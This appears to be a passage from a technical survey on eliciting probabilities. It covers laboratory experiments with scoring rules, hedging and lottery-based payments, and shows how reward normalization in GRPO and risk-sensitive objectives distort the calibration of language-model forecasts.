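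At ordinary levels of risk aversion, hedging in this game would have benefited only players whose beliefs fell within a narrow range. Blanco and colleagues therefore designed a second experiment, in Copenhagen, in which the hedge was as obvious as they could make it. Two players each chose X or Y. If they made the same choice, both got nothing from the game. If they differed, the one who chose X earned 16 and the other earned 14. Each player also guessed the other's choice and said how sure they were. A guess made with the highest possible confidence paid 15 if right and nothing if wrong. A player who chose X and guessed X with that confidence was certain to earn at least 15, while one who chose X and guessed Y with the same confidence would earn either 31 or nothing.

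| | Payment for both tasks | Payment for one task chosen by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 74 |
| Made a hedging pair of choices | 13 (33%) | 12 (16%) |
| Explained the hedge in a questionnaire | 15 (38%) | 2 (3%) |

The difference in choices is borderline significant, with a p-value of 0.058 or 0.048 depending on the test. The questionnaires provide clearer evidence, because 11 of the 13 people who hedged when both tasks were paid explained how the hedge worked. Four others explained the hedge but did not use it. Some participants wrote that they were willing to take the risk. Others expected most people to hedge by choosing X, so they chose Y and guessed X. These people reported their beliefs honestly, but the payment scheme had changed what they believed the other player would do.

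The experiment shows when people notice a hedge, but it does not measure how much hedging changes a stated probability. The payments for guesses did not follow a proper scoring rule, and a risk-neutral person would always have claimed the greatest certainty. Blanco and colleagues chose this scheme to make hedging easier to detect.

The 12 people who made a hedging pair of choices when only one task counted could not have reduced their risk in the usual sense. Many seem to have chosen roughly at random. But four explained that they wanted to be certain of getting one of the two tasks right, which gave them a 50% chance of winning. Someone who thought the other player had a 70% chance of choosing X could have had a 70% chance of winning by choosing Y and guessing X. Ordinary risk aversion cannot justify settling for 50%, but ambiguity aversion can, if the person doesn't trust their estimate.

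Another version, with 28 people, added a guess that paid a safe amount. Many people chose it and hedging almost disappeared, even though hedging was still the better way to avoid risk. Blanco and colleagues suggest that people stopped looking for ways to avoid risk once they had found an easy one. Someone who only calculated which reports maximise utility would not have predicted this.

### Quadratic, logarithmic and linear rules

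All strictly proper rules give a risk-neutral person the same best report. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, tested whether people's reports are also the same in practice. They showed 48 Princeton students replays of a two-player game from an earlier experiment and asked each student 35 times for the probability of a player's next move. A third of the students were paid by a quadratic rule and a third by a logarithmic one. The rest were paid by a linear rule, which pays in proportion to the probability given to what happened and so makes the most extreme report best. All reports had to be between 10% and 90%, because the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

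| Rule | Average distance of reports from 50% | Share of reports at 10% or 90% | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 16.4 points | 19.6% | 0.30 |
| Logarithmic | 10.2 points | 2.5% | 0.31 |
| Linear | 19.4 points | 33.2% | −0.17 |

The calibration slope is how many points the actual frequency of a move rose for each one-point rise in the reported probability. It would be 1 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0 for one whose reports carried no information. Under the linear rule, people did exaggerate more, and their reports had no significant relation to what happened. But only a third of the reports were at the limits, where a risk-neutral person should have put nearly all of them.

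The two proper rules also produced different reports, with those under the logarithmic rule much closer to 50%. One likely reason is that cautious people wanted to avoid that rule's heaviest penalties, although Bickel's calculations for risk-averse forecasters gave the opposite result. We can't tell from Palfrey and Wang's data which rule's reports were closer to what the students believed, because nobody knew their beliefs and the calibration slopes were almost equal.

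The people who played the original game also made forecasts under a quadratic rule, while earning money from their own moves. Their calibration slope was only 0.03. Their stake in the game may have distorted their reports, but they also attended a different university and received different instructions. Their forecasts were on average 24 points from 50%, the same as for extra observers whom Palfrey and Wang allowed to report any number from 0% to 100%. The players were less accurate than the observers, but their forecasts were no more extreme.

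People may also need practice before a rule's incentives affect their reports. Schotter and Trevino describe a 1989 experiment in which Nelson and Bessler asked participants who had tested as risk neutral to forecast 40 values of a random series. Some earned money under a quadratic rule and others under a linear one. The two groups' reports did not differ significantly over the first 15 forecasts, but later they did. A flawed payment rule may therefore have little effect on people who have just read the instructions, and more on people it has rewarded many times, as happens to a model in training.

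## Which remedies worked on people in the laboratory

If an experimenter knows a risk-averse person's utility function u, they can remove the reason to misreport by paying u⁻¹(S), the amount of money whose utility is S, where S is any proper score. The person then values each payment at S, so truthful reporting again maximizes their expected utility. *Lossed in translation* traces this remedy to a 1969 paper by Robert Winkler. Liu and Saona cite a general version published by Fang and colleagues in 2010.

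### Payments fitted to one person

If a person's utility function is u(x) = √x, the experimenter pays them the square of the quadratic score. An honest report of 0.75 then pays 0.88 if the event happens and 0.19 if it does not, instead of 0.94 and 0.44. The same person would report 0.69 if the score were not squared.

The same payments would badly distort the reports of someone who is risk neutral. That person would behave like someone with u(x) = x² under the ordinary rule, and would report certainty when their belief was only 0.75. The adjustment removes an error of 6 percentage points for one person but creates an error of 25 points for the risk-neutral person.

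Liu and Saona work out every rule that is proper for a person with utility −e^(−θs), where s is the payment and θ measures risk aversion. Such a person wants the average of e^(−θs) to be as low as possible. One rule that meets their conditions, with payments between 0 and 1, is

s = −(1/θ) ln[e^(−θ) + (1 − e^(−θ))(x − r)²],

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The average of e^(−θs) is then a constant plus a positive multiple of the expected Brier penalty, so the truthful report minimises it. As θ approaches zero, the rule turns into the ordinary quadratic rule.

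They also prove that no rule with fixed payments can recover exact probabilities from people with every degree of risk aversion. An extremely risk-averse person cares only about the smaller of the two possible payments. For honesty to be this person's best choice at every belief, all reports between 0 and 1 must have the same smaller payment. If two reports have that smaller payment in the same outcome, they must also pay the same in the other outcome, or everyone would choose the better one. That leaves at most two pairs of payments, one paying more if the event happens and the other paying more if it does not. People switch between them at a belief of 1/2, so someone with a belief of 0.75 earns the same from reporting 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9.

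Liu and Saona cite a similar 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert that covers a much broader class of preferences. Fixed payments can generally reveal only whether a person thinks an event is more likely than not, while paying people in chances of winning a prize can reveal the exact probability they assign to it.

### Paying in chances of winning

Hossain and Okui (2009) developed a general method of this kind in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. The person reports r. Once the outcome is known, the experimenter computes the Brier penalty and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The person receives a fixed prize A if the penalty is below that number, and a smaller amount B otherwise. The chance of winning A is therefore 1 minus the penalty.

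Only two amounts are possible, so the person's expected utility is

u(B) + [u(A) − u(B)] × P(win).

The shape of u between A and B has no effect. Anyone who prefers A to B should simply maximise the chance of winning, which is

P(win) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The chance of winning is highest when the report r equals the belief p. Someone with a belief of 0.75 has an 81.25% chance of winning if they report it honestly and a 75% chance if they report 0.5.

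The rule works even if people don't maximise expected utility, as long as they always prefer a higher chance of the better prize. Hossain and Okui show that it also works for people who replace probabilities with decision weights, provided that the weights rise with the probabilities and people do not see the losing payment as a gain.

Hossain and Okui cite a 1999 experiment by Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink that gave some reason to doubt this would work in practice. In that experiment, lottery prizes failed to make people behave as if risk neutral, and did much worse than money. In Hossain and Okui's own experiment, 153 students at Hokkaido University saw how many of 100 balls in an urn were red, blue or black, and reported the probability of a given draw. After ten practice rounds, each student made one paid report under the binarized rule and one under the quadratic rule. The published version,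 *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), finds that reports were closer to the true probability under the binarized rule.

Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) point out in *Replication* that these students read the instructions for both rules before reporting, which may have made the purpose of the experiment obvious. Hossain and Okui had also excluded some of the least accurate reports. Erkal and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 120 students in Melbourne, compared people who had seen only one rule, and excluded nobody. The table shows the results for urns in which 10, 25, 75 or 90 of the 100 balls were red.

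| Attitude to risk | Average error, binarized | Average error, quadratic | Distance from 50%, binarized | Distance from 50%, quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 9 points | 15 points | 25 points | 19 points |
| Risk neutral | 12 points | 10 points | 23 points | 26 points |
| Risk loving | 11 points | 11 points | 21 points | 29 points |

The binarized rule did better than the quadratic rule but did not make people's reports accurate. It reduced error among risk-averse people, as the theory predicts, and the differences in error for the other two groups were not statistically significant. Honest reports would have been 32.5 percentage points from 50% on average, but under the binarized rule all three groups' reports were much closer to 50%.

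### Naming an equally good lottery

The lottery procedure that Kadane and colleagues compared with scoring rules also rewards people with chances of winning. Each person names a number r, which economists call the matching probability. It is the winning chance that makes a lottery as attractive as a bet on the event. The experimenter then draws a random number k between 0 and 1. If k is above r, the person plays a lottery with winning chance k. Otherwise, the person keeps the bet and wins the prize if the event happens.

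*Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* traces the method to a 1961 paper by Smith, and Edi Karni analysed it formally in 2009. According to *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, Karni assumes only that people have well-defined probabilities and prefer a higher chance of the larger prize.

Someone who reports r has an overall chance of winning of

(1 − r²)/2 + rp = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2,

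which is highest at r = p. The reason is that an honest person gets the lottery exactly when it offers a better chance than the bet. If someone with a belief of 0.75 reports 0.6 and the experimenter draws 0.7, that person swaps a 75% chance of winning for a 70% chance. Small misreports cost even less than under the binarized rule. Reporting 0.7 at a belief of 0.8 lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with one point under the binarized rule.

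The way experimenters present the choice affects how well the method works. Karni described one version in which people state a number and another in which the lottery's chance of winning rises until they switch to it. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* finds the rising version more accurate when enough participants fail to see that honesty is best. In 2016, Charles Holt and Angela Smith compared stating a number, choosing from a menu of lotteries, and the quadratic rule. For an event with a known probability of 50%, between 20% and 33% of reports were wrong.

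### When the prize is worth more in one outcome

Paying in chances still relies on the prize being worth the same whether or not the event happens. Suppose winning adds v₁ to a person's utility if the event happens and v₀ if it does not. Under both the binarized rule and the matching method, the best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × v₁/v₀.

Suppose the square-root reporter has a belief of 0.75, can win a prize of 1, and gets a bonus of 1 if the event happens. Winning the prize adds √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41 to utility if the event happens and 1 if it does not, so the best report is 0.55. Under the quadratic rule with the same bonus, the best report was 0.63, so the remedy for risk aversion can make the bias from a stake larger.

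Hossain and Okui think people are unlikely to have a stake in the outcome of a random draw in a laboratory. Such stakes are much more likely in politics. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, notes that Democrats and Republicans may state different chances of winning an election partly because each side exaggerates its own candidate's chances. Tsakas proposes a way to detect such exaggeration with one extra question.

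The experimenter first asks a Democrat for the probability that the Democratic candidate will win, using a binarized rule. The Democrat then chooses between two coin tosses. The first either pays the prize and makes a donation to the candidate's campaign, or does neither. The second either pays the prize or makes the donation, but never both. If the donation raises the perceived chance of victory from p to p′, the first coin toss is better by

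½(p′ − p)(v₁ − v₀).

Someone who prefers the first therefore values the prize more if the candidate wins, and must have overstated the chance of victory, while someone who prefers the second must have understated it. The answer shows the direction of the bias but not its size.

### Correcting reports afterwards

An experimenter can also keep the payments the same and correct people's misreports afterwards, as Offerman and colleagues proposed in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians*. They first ask each person about many events with known probabilities, under the quadratic rule, and fit a curve to the reports. They then ask about the event of interest and use the curve to estimate the belief behind the report. If someone reports 0.69 for events with a probability of 0.75, a later report of 0.69 probably reflects a belief of 0.75.

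The curve captures the combined effect of risk aversion and decision weights, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how much each contributes. But the correction works only if different beliefs lead to different reports, so no curve can recover the beliefs of the risk-loving reporter who claims certainty whenever p is above 2/3.

The distortion must also be the same for the known and unknown events. Hossain and Okui doubt that it always is, because a person's utility function and decision weights may depend on the context. The Ouagadougou experiment supports this doubt. The curve for simple dice events would correct a report of 76% to about 82%, but people typically reported 76% for events that depended on the sum of dice and had a 90% chance. Part of the gap between 82% and 90% may come from mistaken arithmetic, which this method is not meant to correct. Reports also changed with the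 size of the payments, so a curve measured at low stakes would not work at high ones.

### Paying for one task at random

The remedies so far deal with one report at a time. To stop people from hedging between tasks, as some did in the Copenhagen experiment, experimenters can pay for only one task, chosen at random. With two tasks, a person's expected utility is then half the expected utility of the first task's payment plus half that of the second's, so neither task can insure against a low payment on the other.

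This reasoning assumes that a choice in the first task does not affect the payment for the second. *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when people report beliefs about their own choices. For example, a quiz might pay $1 for a correct answer and up to $2, under the quadratic rule, for stating the probability that the answer is correct. A coin toss decides which payment counts. If a participant's best answer has a 40% chance of being right, choosing it and reporting 40% earns an average of ½ × $0.40 + ½ × $1.52 = $0.96. Choosing an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% earns an average of ½ × $2 = $1.00.

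Matching probabilities avoid the problem in this quiz. An honest reporter's chance of winning is (1 + p²)/2, which rises with the probability p that the answer is right. It is 58% for the best answer and 50% for a deliberately wrong one. Under the binarized rule, the chances are 76% and 100%. The two methods give the same incentives when the reporter cannot affect the event, but very different ones in this quiz, where the reporter chooses the answer.

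Pęski and Stewart require a payment scheme to make the truthful report uniquely best without changing the best choices in the main task. For some questions, no scheme can do both. Such a scheme always exists for questions about the payoff a person expects from the main task. On a test with several questions, such a scheme also exists for asking people how much they expect their score to improve between two parts, but not for asking the probability that their score is above a certain threshold.

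Suppose two answers to the first question are equally likely to be right, but one is more likely to be right when the answer to the second question is also right. The test gives no reason to prefer either, but the chance of getting both questions right depends on which one the person chooses, so a payment for reporting that chance can favour one of them.

Researchers can also avoid the problem by asking for the probability of every possible answer, because those probabilities do not depend on which answer the person chose. They then only need to pick either the choice or the full set of probabilities at random and pay for that one. But with many possible answers, this would take more time and could make the reports noisier.

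### What happens when people see the payments

The case for the binarized rule assumes people recognise that honest reports give them the best chance of winning. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with 299 students in Pittsburgh. A computer chose a red or a blue urn, and the students knew the chance of red, such as 8 in 10. They then reported the probability that it had chosen red, for a chance to win $8. An honest report only had to repeat the number they had just read, and Danz and colleagues counted any other report as false.

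All participants read that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning. They were split into five groups of about 60, which differed in what else they learned about the payments. The first group chose a guess by moving a slider, and saw the chance of winning with each urn as they moved it. The second group also had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The third read only a short verbal description, and the fourth received no details. The fifth also started without details, but after each of the ten rounds they saw what chance of winning their guesses had earned.

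| What the group saw | False reports, true chance 50% | False reports, other chances | Too close to 50% | Too extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning chances | 25% | 53% | 28% | 17% |
| Winning chances and calculator | 22% | 40% | 17% | 16% |
| Verbal description | 20% | 28% | 11% | 13% |
| No details | 24% | 20% | 6% | 11% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 24% | 20% | 3% | 15% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 26% | 41% | 9% | 28% |

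The last two columns divide up the false reports in the column before them, leaving out those on the wrong side of 50%.

When the true chance was not 50%, people who saw the winning chances made false reports more than twice as often as those who saw no details. Many of the extra false reports were too close to 50%. If the true chance that the urn is red is 80%, an honest report wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% when it is blue. A report of 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time instead. This lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, and it looks attractive to someone who doesn't weight the two chances properly. Some students said they reported 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning.

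The students' attitudes to risk, which the economists measured separately, did not predict their false reports. The calculator helped, so some people had probably failed to combine the two chances correctly. Danz and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the false reports to this failure. Another 38% would have occurred even if the students had been given no details of the payments, and the remaining 37% may reflect a wish to hedge even when the prize is fixed.

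The feedback group is most like a model in training, because its members learned about the payments from the results of their earlier reports. Their rate of false reports doubled when the true chance was not 50%, but barely changed when it was. Danz and colleagues see this as further evidence of a pull towards 50%, but most of the increase came from reports that were too extreme. This may be because the likelier urn is usually the right one, and an extreme report then earns a higher chance of winning. These figures come from only 60 people and the first two and last two rounds of the session, so they are weak evidence about the direction of the errors.

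### Behavioural incentive compatibility

Danz and colleagues argue that a payment rule should be incentive compatible in practice as well as in theory, and propose two minimum conditions. First, telling people about the incentives should make their reports more truthful. Second, most people should pick the option that is supposed to be best when they see only the incentives, with no mention of beliefs.

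The binarized rule also fails the second condition. The economists asked 162 people to choose one of 11 pairs of lottery tickets, each with a red ticket and a blue one. The tickets had the same winning chances as the binarized rule offers. The red ticket had either a 20% or a 30% chance of being the one that counted. Most people did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, 51% chose a pair whose two winning chances were too close together, and 20% chose one where they were too far apart. When red had a 30% chance, the figures were 38% and 19%. Nobody had told the participants which choice was best, so the test was harder than reporting a belief.

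The quadratic rule did not meet the first condition. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, those given details of the payments made false reports 39% of the time when the chance was not 50%, compared with 26% for those not given the details.

These biases can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 study by Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund, which found that men entered competitions more often than women, partly because they were more confident of winning. Among 74 people who saw no details of the binarized payments, men rated their chance of winning 15 percentage points higher than women who performed equally well did. Among 68 who saw the details, the difference was only 4 points and not statistically significant. Controlling for these beliefs reduced the gender gap in entry from 26 to 15 points in the first group, but did not reduce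 it in the second. The economists tried to reconstruct the first group's results from the second group's reports and failed, so correcting reports afterwards may not undo the bias.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the data from the Pittsburgh laboratory and confirmed the pull towards 50%. This supports the original analysis but does not show whether new participants would behave the same way.

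### Simple questions, paid and unpaid

If people report best when they know little about the payments, experimenters might do as well not paying for accuracy at all. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) review the evidence in *Experimental methods* and conclude that unpaid reports seem as good as those from rather complex payment schemes.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested a flat fee, matching probabilities and the binarized rule on 470 people from Amazon's online labour market. The three groups were equally accurate on average about events with known probabilities, such as dice rolls, though payment for accuracy helped less-educated participants. With payment for accuracy, fewer people also answered exactly 50% when asked about their own or other people's factual knowledge, especially under the binarized rule. Burdea and Woon suggest that payment encouraged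 people to think about a question instead of giving an easy answer.

A later online study was less favourable to payment. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found larger errors under the binarized rule than in unpaid reports. Matching probabilities also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort than unpaid reporting. Being good with probabilities helped people under the matching method but not under the binarized rule. A summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, adds that people who found the matching method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate as a result.

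Both studies measured accuracy on events whose probabilities people could calculate, so neither shows that payment is useless for beliefs that take work to form. Burdea and Woon also note that in laboratory studies, paid reports predict people's own behaviour better than unpaid ones, though they are no more accurate.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise answers, which allow simpler and stronger incentives. An experimenter can ask which outcome is most likely and pay a prize if it occurs. With two outcomes, this is equivalent to the fixed-payment rule that Liu and Saona found to be proper for every degree of risk aversion. The original study of competition asked such a question, paying people $1 for correctly guessing their rank in a group of four. When María Recalde and Lise Vesterlund repeated the study with 263 people in 2022, they again found a gender gap in confidence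 that explained part of the gender gap in entering the competition. But Pęski and Stewart point out that even this payment can distort behaviour, because someone who expects to lose the competition could perform badly on purpose to collect the prize for predicting last place.

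## How the learning algorithm can change the incentive

A plain policy gradient follows the average reward, so the algorithm is risk neutral whatever preferences the model itself may have. But many training algorithms transform rewards before averaging them, and some of these transformations change which report is best. GRPO's standard-deviation normalization is the best-studied case.

### Training with and without normalization

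Bereket and Leskovec first tested normalization on 10,000 artificial yes/no questions in 20 categories, each with a randomly chosen probability of "yes". Their model was only a table of the probabilities of choosing each report from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category. They rewarded its reports with the logarithmic rule. Without normalization, the reports matched the true probabilities. With normalization, they went to 0.99 in every category where "yes" was more likely than not, and to 0.01 in every other category.

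They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on the gene experiments and tested it on genes it had not seen in training. They also tried PPO and RLOO, two methods that don't divide by the standard deviation. RLOO compares each output with the average of the others in its group.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial questions | AUROC, artificial questions | Calibration error, genes | AUROC, genes |
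|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without normalization | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

The error of 0.239 is what one would expect from reports at the limits. Categories where the chance of "yes" was above one half averaged about 75%, but the model reported 99% for all of them. AUROC fell because the model no longer distinguished a 60% chance from a 95% chance.

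Normalization hardly affected how often the reports were on the correct side of 50%. They were on the correct side 75% of the time for the artificial questions under every algorithm, and 67% or 68% of the time for the genes. A developer who tracked only this accuracy would have missed the problem.

Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model, caused the overconfidence. On the artificial questions, reports were equally overconfident with and without clipping.

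### How normalization cancels the scoring rule

In the earlier example, the four forecasts were 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 for an event that happens three times in four. Under the Brier score, the average advantage was 0.05 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.07 for the forecast of 0.7. The standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.18 if the event happens and 0.27 if it does not, because the Brier score penalises confident forecasts heavily when they are wrong. Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation for that outcome therefore enlarges the gains from a right forecast more than the losses from a wrong one. The average advantage becomes 0.45 for the forecast of 0.9 and 0.42 for the forecast of 0.7, so training now favours the overconfident forecast.

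Bereket and Leskovec give the same explanation in general terms. In a large group, normalization divides the rewards by σ₁ if the event happens and by σ₀ if it does not, where σ₁ and σ₀ are the typical standard deviations of the group's rewards in the two cases. These are equal when the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so normalization does little harm at first. As reports gather above one half, σ₀ becomes larger than σ₁. This pushes the reports higher, which widens the gap further. Simulations showed this pattern under both the logarithmic rule and the Brier score. Bereket and Leskovec suspect that it holds for strictly proper rules in general, but they do not prove it.

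A short calculation, which is not in their paper, supports this for any smooth proper rule once the reports in a group are close together. Let r̄ be the average report and s the standard deviation of the reports. As the theory of scoring rules showed, a small increase in a report raises the payment in proportion to (1 − r)g″(r) if the event happens. A report r therefore beats the group's average reward by about

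(1 − r̄)g″(r̄)(r − r̄),

and the standard deviation of the rewards is about (1 − r̄)g″(r̄)s. Dividing the first by the second leaves (r − r̄)/s. If the event does not happen, the same steps give −(r − r̄)/s. Everything specific to the scoring rule has cancelled. With a true probability of p, the average advantage is

(2p − 1)(r − r̄)/s with normalization,

g″(r̄)(p − r̄)(r − r̄) without it.

Without normalization, the push towards higher or lower reports disappears when the average report reaches p. With normalization, the direction of the push depends only on whether p is above one half, so it never reverses. Reports for events with chances of 51% and 99% both end up at the highest value allowed, though reports for the 51% event get there more slowly.

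This is the same incentive as under the linear rule that Palfrey and Wang tested on students, where the expected payment also changes with the report at a rate proportional to 2p − 1. The calculation is only approximate when reports are far apart, except in groups of two, where normalization preserves only which report scored higher. It also leaves out the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

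### The target moves with the reports

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to events with any number of outcomes. Let qₖ be the true probability of outcome k, σₖ the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens, and ε the tiny constant. In a large group, normalization makes the model train towards

q̃ₖ = [qₖ/(σₖ + ε)] / Σⱼ[qⱼ/(σⱼ + ε)]

instead of qₖ. The two are the same only if the standard deviation is equal for every outcome. The target also changes during training, because each σₖ depends on the model's current reports.

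For a yes/no event with reports close together, σ₁ and σ₀ are in the ratio (1 − r̄) to r̄. If ε is negligible, the formula becomes

target odds = true odds × r̄/(1 − r̄).

This looks like the response function of a risk-averse person, with the current reported odds in place of the ratio of marginal utilities. If a model honestly reports 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, the target odds are 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Once the reports reach 0.9, the target is 0.96, and it stays above the reports as they continue to rise.

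The target is not always overconfident. If the reports for the same event were around 0.2, the target would be 0.43, so training would correctly raise the reports, but toward a value that is still too low. Ye and colleagues prove that normalization makes the target at least as extreme as the truth when more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. Otherwise, normalization can flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes.

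They tested this by training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news articles and forecast events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Each group contained 16 forecasts for the same question and date. The table shows results for 3,188 test forecasts. The Brier penalty here adds up the squared gaps for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2.

| Reward used in training | Normalization | Brier penalty | Logarithmic score | Unusable forecasts |
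|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier penalty of 0.731, so training with normalization made its forecasts no better and probably worse. Each unusable forecast counted as a penalty of 2, which accounts for about half the difference between the two models trained on the Brier score. It accounts for none of the difference between the other two models, so comparing those two gives clearer evidence. Normalization did not significantly change how often the outcome the forecast rated most likely was the one that happened. It mostly harmed calibration, and the probabilities were too extreme.

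The formula assumes that all forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, but in the experiment each of the 16 forecasts came from a separate search. The paper's significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for chance differences between training runs.

### Other forecasting experiments

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this problem in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on Polymarket questions with the Brier score. With normalization, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%, many of them exactly at those limits. Without normalization, the share was 7.9%. Some events are nearly certain, so these shares alone do not show which model was better calibrated. But a version without normalization, trained on more questions, had a calibration error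 of 0.054, compared with 0.089 before training.

Removing normalization caused some outputs to switch between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or turn into gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text. Normalization keeps the size of updates steady, and without it a few unusual rewards can have a large effect.

Many developers also use a KL penalty, which penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) dropped both this penalty and normalization in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They argue that the penalty makes a model trade forecast quality against staying close to the original model. A weak penalty may do little harm, since Bereket and Leskovec kept a small one in the gene experiment and still got well-calibrated reports without normalization.

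*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) used normalization and found the opposite of overconfidence. Its models, trained on questions that had already been resolved, settled on 50% for every question. Levy blamed the noise in learning from single outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he regrets keeping normalization and says that doing so weakens these results. The calculation above offers one possible explanation, which Levy did not test. If a model cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones, and about half of the events happen, normalization does not push its forecasts up or down on average.

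Noise can also be a problem by itself. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it according to who won did not work. When they instead rewarded it for estimates close to how often teams had won from similar situations in the past, its calibration matched the betting market's. Levy's most successful models also learned from probability estimates, in their case Polymarket prices.

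Comparing forecasts with a fixed probability also removes the bias that normalization causes. The spread of rewards in a group no longer depends on whether the event happened, so dividing rewards by it doesn't change which report is best. But this requires a good estimate of the probability in advance, and the model will learn any errors in that estimate.

### When each output has its own answer

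In all these experiments, the forecasts in a group concerned the same event. But when a model answers a question and states its confidence, one group can contain both right and wrong answers. Normalization then divides the rewards for both by the same number, so it doesn't favour one over the other. In a large group where 75% of the answers are right, the best confidence is still 75%.

Normalization changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) recounts a result for the usual reward, which depends only on whether an answer is right. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, normalization with a large group trains it to increase 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is 1/√[p(1 − p)], so very easy and very hard questions get extra weight. The best answer to any one question stays the same, because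 the function always rises with p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) finds that GRPO also optimises a rising function of p with finite groups.

This protection fails when all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong. A model that gives the same answer every time is again forecasting a single event. Small groups have a similar problem even if the answers vary. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, all four answers in a group will be right 66% of the time and all wrong only once in 10,000 groups. In an all-right group, normalization turns tiny differences in confidence into large advantages for the most confident answers. In a mixed group, small differences in confidence matter much less because most of the spread comes from the difference between right and wrong answers. Training therefore pushes confidence upwards overall once the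 stated confidences are close together. With 64 answers per question, as in the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, only about 0.1% of groups would be all right, and the bias would be much smaller.

### Training that is deliberately risk-seeking or risk-averse

Some researchers change the risk attitude of training on purpose. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, wanted models to find unusual solutions to mathematics problems. For each prompt, they replaced the average reward with

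(1/β) ln E[e^(βS)],

where S is the reward and E is the average over the model's possible outputs. As β approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average. A positive β gives more weight to the best outputs and a negative β to the worst. Jiang and colleagues used a positive β, and their models became more likely to find at least one correct solution in many attempts. *Exploring More, Reasoning Better* (2026) adapts the approach to diffusion language models, which build up a text by gradually revealing its words.

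*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used β = −2 to make AI agents more careful. The tasks included rare, hidden hazards, and the agents could avoid harm by checking before they acted. On one benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model caused harm in 31.2% of hazardous episodes before training, 86.3% after ordinary GRPO and none after the risk-averse version.

They also tried multiplying the penalties by four or eight under ordinary GRPO, but most hazardous episodes still ended in harm. Once a penalty accounts for most of the spread in rewards, normalization largely cancels any further increase, much as it cancels the heavy penalty for a confident wrong forecast.

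A third approach optimises the average reward of only the worst outputs, such as the worst half. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this objective, known as conditional value at risk.

These papers do not test how their methods affect stated probabilities, but we can predict the effects from their formulas. The table shows the best report under the Brier score when the true probability is 0.75. In the last column, 75% of the model's answers are right, and the reward covers only the stated confidence.

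| Training objective | All outputs forecast one event | Each output has its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average reward with normalization | Highest report allowed | 0.75 in a large group |
| Exponential, β = −2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Worst half of rewards | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Unlike normalization, which is a problem when the outputs share one outcome, the risk-sensitive objectives are a problem when the outputs don't. The exponential formula compares outputs within a group. If they all forecast the same event with the same report, they get the same reward S, and the formula returns S. Averaging over many events gives the ordinary expected score, which is highest for an honest report.

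When each output has its own answer, the formula compares the rewards for right and wrong answers, so it works like a person's utility function. The best report satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(β(2r − 1)).

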